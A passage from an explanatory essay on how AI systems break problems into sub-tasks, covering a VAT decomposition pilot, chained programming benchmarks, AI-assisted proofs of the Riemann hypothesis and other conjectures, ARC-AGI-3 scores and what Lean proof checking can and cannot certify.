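In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) kept the sub-tasks the same and changed only how many workers shared them. The job was to work out the value-added tax on a sale, often between two countries. It always involved five decisions: what kind of goods or services were sold, which country's rules applied, what the rate was, whether the sale was exempt, and whether the customer had to account for the tax instead of the supplier. Each worker was a call to the same model with its own instructions, and it saw only the information it was supposed to need for its decisions.

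With two workers, one made the first two decisions and the other made the last three. With three, the first two workers made one decision each and the third made the last three. With five, each worker made one decision. Each arrangement had 200 runs.

| Workers | Accuracy (%) | Wrong runs | First error: which country | First error: rate | First error: who accounts for the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
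| 1 | 72.0 | 56 | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 83.0 | 34 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 34 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 77.0 | 46 | 6 | 1 | 39 |

A single worker often made an early mistake about which country's rules applied. With five workers, most errors came in the final decision, where a worker had to reconcile four records it had not written. The arrangements in between produced the fewest errors, which fits the idea that steps can be too large or too small.

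But this was a pilot study with only 40 invented cases, each run five times. Repeating a case shows how much the model's answers vary, but not how the arrangement would do on other cases. The difference between two workers and five was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 12.5. Santos had decided beforehand that a middle arrangement would have to clearly beat both extremes, and neither middle arrangement did. The 11-point advantage of two workers over one was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

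A pilot like this can suggest a pattern and show how large a proper test needs to be, which Santos puts at about 90 cases. The pilot can't establish that two or three workers are best, even for this kind of tax decision.

A pilot also exposed a design fault that caused context to be lost. The worker that calculated the tax received the invoice amounts only if an earlier worker had copied them into its record, so the two-worker system failed every case that needed an amount. Whoever divided this familiar job into five sensible parts had still overlooked information that one part needed. Santos corrected the fault and ran the main experiment again.

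In each case, Santos then planted a wrong record that looked valid. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker and by 46 to 48.5 points when the work was divided among two or more, because later workers treated the record as fact and the error spread.

The single worker reached the study's highest accuracy, 88%, when a forced timeout made it start again. Santos had included the timeouts to test whether each arrangement could recover, and had not expected any arrangement to do better than usual. The single worker used nearly three times as many tokens as normal, but the result suggests that extra attempts at the whole job may sometimes help more than a finer split.

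### Joining problems together

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CODEWALK*, made longer tasks by joining existing programming problems. In one type of task, each program passes its output to the next, and the model has to work out how the running time of the whole chain grows with the size of the input. On single programs, Kimi-K3 was right 63.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 68.8%. On chains of ten, their accuracy fell to 38.8% and 35.0%.

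In a chain of programs, the running time of one program depends on how much data the previous one produces. A program that takes time proportional to n log n on n items takes about n² log n if the previous program produces n² items. A worker who saw only the second program could correctly report n log n, but the answer for the whole chain would still be wrong.

Fang and colleagues tried three other types of task. The table gives the percentage solved by Kimi-K3, then by GPT-5.6-Sol.

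| Task | One problem | Three joined | Ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 63.8 / 68.8 | 48.8 / 57.5 | 38.8 / 35.0 |
| Completing proofs that programs are correct | 87.9 / 94.0 | 57.9 / 35.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Judging whether two programs do the same thing | 95.3 / 98.8 | 90.5 / 89.3 | 73.3 / 72.3 |
| Repairing bugs | 82.0 / 100.0 | 43.5 / 78.6 | not tested |

More chances to make a mistake can't explain all of these failures. If GPT-5.6-Sol completed each proof independently 94% of the time, it would complete about 54% of the chains of ten, but it completed none. A proof in a chain has to establish what the next function relies on as well as what its own function does. The bugs were also in shared files, so a repair for one could interfere with a repair for another. GPT-5.6-Sol could fix every bug separately, so all its failures on the joined tasks came from having to fix the bugs together.

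The models received each joined task whole, so these results don't measure the effect of splitting it. They do show that splitting a task back into its original problems would not be enough. For the running-time chains, a good decomposition would include two questions about each program: how long it takes and how much output it produces. Both are easy to understand, but someone has to realise that the second one matters.

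### When the steps come with the task

Smaller steps help when a short note can carry everything the next step needs, and when the model usually gets each step right and its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. They do harm when the note leaves something out, or when the model keeps making the same mistake and later steps can't correct it. A system could start with small steps and use larger ones where attempts give different results, as LEAD does. But nobody has a general way to find the best step size in advance, and *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) lists this as an open question.

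When a system succeeds with steps that somebody else supplied, that is weak evidence that it could have chosen them itself. Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, report that a team of AI agents chose shares better, on past Japanese market data, when it was given more detailed tasks. The researchers took those tasks from the routines of professional analysts. The detailed version mostly replaced the raw figures with standard financial indicators, which generations of analysts had already worked out how to choose and calculate.

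When a model chooses the steps, its ability can affect the results. In *StructRL* (2026), a language model divided robot tasks into stages that a training system used to measure progress. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B lowered the robot's success rate from 49.1% to 45.7%. The loss may have been modest because everyday tasks have fairly obvious stages.

In the harbour case, even if voting made the answers about price, performance and permits almost perfectly reliable, the system would still recommend releasing the microbe. Voting on which questions to ask could make the result worse. If one draft list in twenty includes the recall question and the other nineteen contain only the usual three, a vote between the two lists that requires a lead of three would choose the list with the recall question about once in 7,000 tries.

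Pooling the drafts would work better for choosing questions. Twenty independent drafts would include the recall question at least once about 64% of the time. The system would then have to recognise that this one unusual suggestion was worth keeping. If no draft ever mentions recall, drawing more of them won't help.

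## AI systems on problems nobody had solved or seen before

Unusual suggestions are easier to evaluate in mathematics because a computer can check the proofs they lead to. Partly for that reason, the clearest cases of AI systems solving previously unsolved problems are mathematical. Who broke the problem down varies among these cases.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. It says that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which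 a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of writing a conventional paper. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a simpler, related hypothesis, which uses a trick for counting points. Suppose a polynomial of degree 1,000 is zero at every point to be counted, but not zero everywhere. It has at most 1,000 zeros, so there are at most 1,000 points. If it is zero ten times over at each point, as (x − 3)¹⁰ is at 3, there are at most 100. This repetition, called multiplicity, is hard to reproduce with whole numbers because that would require something like taking the derivative of a whole number.

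In early October, OpenAI had released a result whose argument Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's without the multiplicity. To someone who knew Stepanov's proof, this suggested the sub-question of what could replace multiplicity. The answer was a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift in the chain mimics some multiplicity. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is about √X lifts when the sum runs over primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

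Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of the announcement, in which Alpöge describes guiding the work until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His account divides the main choices roughly like this:

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| See OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's without multiplicity | Alpöge |
| Combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and find the matching situation for the primes | Alpöge |
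| Try chains of theta lifts | Both |
| Make the chain about √X long | Claude |
| Work out the parts that Alpöge knew least about | Mostly Claude |

The division is approximate. Alpöge wrote the account within days of finishing, Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge admits to paraphrasing parts of it that he doesn't fully understand. Still, a person with long training chose the early direction, and the model made at least one decisive choice later. The work took about six weeks and changed course. Two weeks in, for example, they settled on a different weighted sum over the primes.

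The finished proof shows which parts of the decomposition were new. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into 14 components that amount to one hard estimate and two well-understood deductions. Under the estimate, the weighted sum can't rise much above √x, at least on certain long stretches of x. If a zero had real part 0.6, instead of the 0.5 of the critical line, the sum would swing by roughly x^0.6. That is about 16 times √x at x = 10¹², and the ratio grows with x, so the estimate rules out such a zero. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the other side of the line.

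The first split, into an estimate about primes and its consequences for the zeros, was familiar, and all the new choices came in the work on the estimate. We would expect this if the objection is right about some sub-questions and wrong about others.

A map of a finished proof doesn't show how anyone found it, though. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has since broken the argument down again for people who want to study it. His 265-page guide, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen statements in classical terms. An imitator that learned from this guide would see a much tidier decomposition than the one Alpöge and Claude followed.

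### A problem left to the model

Three months earlier, Claude had worked on the same problem with almost no direction. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

Sumner asked it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, other instances of the model working on parts of the job. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but Claude raised the record for the share of zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

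Claude did this by combining two recent lines of work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. In its explanation, Anthropic singles out the choice to treat the zeros on and off the line together in a single space. This looks like a new combination of known steps, the second of the three senses of "unprecedented", and the model seems to have found it itself. It also ended up answering a different question from the one Sumner had asked.

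Sumner mostly contributed messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". These contained no mathematics but may have mattered, because Claude at first doubted that it could make progress. A person therefore handled part of managing the search, which was deciding whether to continue after 650 failures.

Alpöge's guidance may explain why the two attempts had different results, but other things changed too. OpenAI's October argument didn't exist in August, Alpöge may have had a stronger model, and the August attempt was far shorter.

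### Two results from OpenAI

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture they do so only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. Yang Liang (2026), in *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*, reports that the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

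Like the "good" numbers in Boolos's example, the auxiliary equation isn't part of the original problem, so someone had to think of it. The simplest reading is that the model did, since it wrote the proof. But a finished proof can't show whether a person suggested looking for such an equation, or how many others the model tried first.

Two months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces can match under continuous stretching but not under smooth stretching, which allows no creases. The conjecture was that this never happens with the four-dimensional sphere. The model found "exotic" spheres for which it does.

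A disproof of this kind needs a candidate space and an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. If the invariant differs between the candidate and the ordinary sphere, the two don't match smoothly. Most of the work is finding a candidate and an invariant for which this happens.

The model found more than one proof. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI Claims to Have Conquered the Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*, describes six papers totaling about 465 pages. One uses Khovanov homology, an invariant from knot theory, to tell the spheres apart. The Lean proof instead counts solutions to the nonabelian monopole equations. Hanneke and colleagues had noted that their theorems exclude problems with several valid proofs, so the theorems don't apply here. An imitator that had learned one of these proofs would look wrong if its proof were checked against the other.

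The Lean proof covers only the central claim, that a counterexample exists. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), a public build report records that the checker accepted the proof. The papers also contain further claims, such as that there are infinitely many exotic spheres.

### What the successes leave out

People hear about these cases because they worked. Estimating how often a model can find a way to break down a new problem also requires data on the failures, which companies seldom publish.

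OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released on 6 October, is a partial exception. It announced a broad set of results from an internal model, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares them with the number of problems attempted. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372. Of those, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. That is a very large number of open problems to solve at once, but on most of the 4,000 the model either didn't find a decomposition that worked or found one and couldn't complete the steps.

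Zhou and colleagues could tell whether a model failed at breaking down a school problem or at solving the parts by writing the sub-questions themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI can run that test on the 3,600 or so open problems without knowing what the model tried. The record is thin even for the successes. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts, and only those ten came with a compressed summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, it is hard to rule out that a prompt contained a useful hint.

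The gaps also matter for training. These few summaries are the closest thing to the records of false starts that Xiang and colleagues found missing from human mathematics. If AI companies publish only polished proofs, later models will have the same trouble learning from them.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* This figure covers more than successes. AI wrote most of the company's production code at the time, so people were often directing work that a model carried out, which resembles a person breaking down a problem and a model solving the parts.

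"Steer" could mean choosing the whole plan or correcting a single detail, and a company may want a person involved whether or not the model needs one. Most code changes are also routine. The figure shows that working alone was still the exception, even at a leading laboratory, but not how often the model lacked a good plan.

### How a prover finds and replaces lemmas

Researchers have described some smaller systems in enough detail to see how the splitting works. One is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It writes proofs in Lean, and its training began with problems that it split as follows:

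1. A large general model sketches a proof in words and turns the sketch into a list of lemmas, leaving a placeholder where each proof should go.
2. A smaller model makes many attempts to prove each lemma, and may assume the earlier ones.
3. If every lemma has a proof, the system combines them, and Lean checks the result.

Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A good sketch would have three steps: n² + n equals n(n + 1), either n or n + 1 is even, and the product is therefore even. Each lemma is a use of Gentzen's cut rule, so the model has to supply it.

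Now suppose the sketch instead uses the lemma "n is even". The theorem would follow from this lemma, but the lemma can't be proved, because n could be 3. DeepSeek's team collected the problems for which every lemma was proved and used them as training data. But a prover that has to solve a particular problem needs a way to recover from a false lemma.

*Hilbert*, by Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), describes a system that can revise how it breaks down a problem. When the system can't prove a lemma, a general model checks whether the lemma is false or badly stated. If it is, the model revises the outline and might, for example, replace "n is even" with "n or n + 1 is even". If the lemma seems true but hard, the system breaks it into smaller lemmas and repeats the process. If that fails too, the system can start again with a new outline.

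On PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university competition, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 49 of 658. Hilbert also used stronger models, so the difference doesn't measure the value of revising a plan. But Hilbert, like Simon's architect, identifies the parts of a problem while working on it.

DeepSeek's system learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning. After the first stage, Ren and colleagues rewarded it for each proof that Lean accepted. Its proofs tended to drift from the planned lemmas, so early in this training the researchers also rewarded proofs that followed the plan. Zenkner and colleagues saw a similar drift when their decomposer received feedback from its solver.

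These cases show that AI systems can take part in choosing new decompositions, and can sometimes do most of the choosing, so they aren't limited to following plans that people have drawn up. But the cases don't show that imitation is enough, because the general models behind the Riemann proof and OpenAI's results were trained partly with reinforcement learning too. The choice of √X theta lifts might have come from patterns in human mathematics, from habits Claude acquired by being rewarded for correct answers, or from both. The safety case for imitation depends on training without those rewards.

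### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small, game-like environments without instructions. Unlike mathematicians, who know what they are trying to prove, players have to work out what counts as winning. They also have to find out what the actions do and then plan how to win. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, and the leading AI models scored under 1%.

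By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% when the software that passes information between the game and the model was adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard software. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes these scores from ARC Prize.

How much of the perfect score to credit to the model depends on what the adaptation did. If it only helped the model keep track of earlier moves, the model still had to find its own goals and sub-goals. If it told the model to test every action, write down a guess about the goal and look for evidence against it, then people supplied part of the plan. It is unclear which description is closer, so 70.3% is the safer measure of what the model can work out by itself. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, which suggests that models can now do most of this work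 without special help.

That is good evidence against a strong form of the objection, because nobody demonstrates how to break down these particular games. But although the details of each environment are new, a familiar approach, "try each action and see what changes", suits nearly all of them. People and models have had plenty of practice with games, and the models had also trained on tasks that reward success.

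A player can also learn safely by trying things, because pressing the wrong button wastes only a few moves and the result appears at once. In the harbour, trying the action to see what changes would mean releasing the microbe.

### What a proof checker can catch

A proof checker offers more protection than feedback from a game, because a wrong proof never counts as a success. Lean rejects both kinds of error in Shin and colleagues' bound: wrong parts and bad rules for combining them. Even a poor choice of lemmas, which can waste any amount of time, can't make Lean accept a false theorem unless the checker is faulty. Christiano hoped to make large searches safe through secure evaluation, and formal mathematics comes close to having it.

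Alpöge, for example, suspected that he had built many strange and inefficient choices into the Riemann proof. Five days after the announcement, a shortened version of about 76,000 lines appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. The first version was therefore more than 200 times longer than it needed to be, which made it nearly unreadable but didn't make it wrong.

Lean still needs someone to give it the right question. To certify the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied four criteria:

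- the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles;
- the code proves that statement and not some other one;
- the proof is valid.

Software can establish the last three criteria. Two tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the standard statement, and several independent programs checked the proof. The first criterion requires people who understand the subject. It was easy to meet here because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.

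For less famous problems, a proof may answer the wrong question. Leech and colleagues noted that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If a translation into Lean left out a condition, a correct proof could settle a different question from the one mathematicians had asked.

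The harbour council's mistake is of this kind. A system could prove that the microbe is cheap, effective and legal, and that releasing it therefore follows from the council's purchasing rule. Every line of the proof would pass, because the mistake was to ask whether the microbe meets the purchasing rule instead of whether the city should release it. No library contains a vetted statement of what the city should want, and experts writing one would themselves have to think of recalling the microbe.

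The council has one test that resembles a checker, the two-year trial in a closed basin, but the system recommended the trial only after asking about recall.
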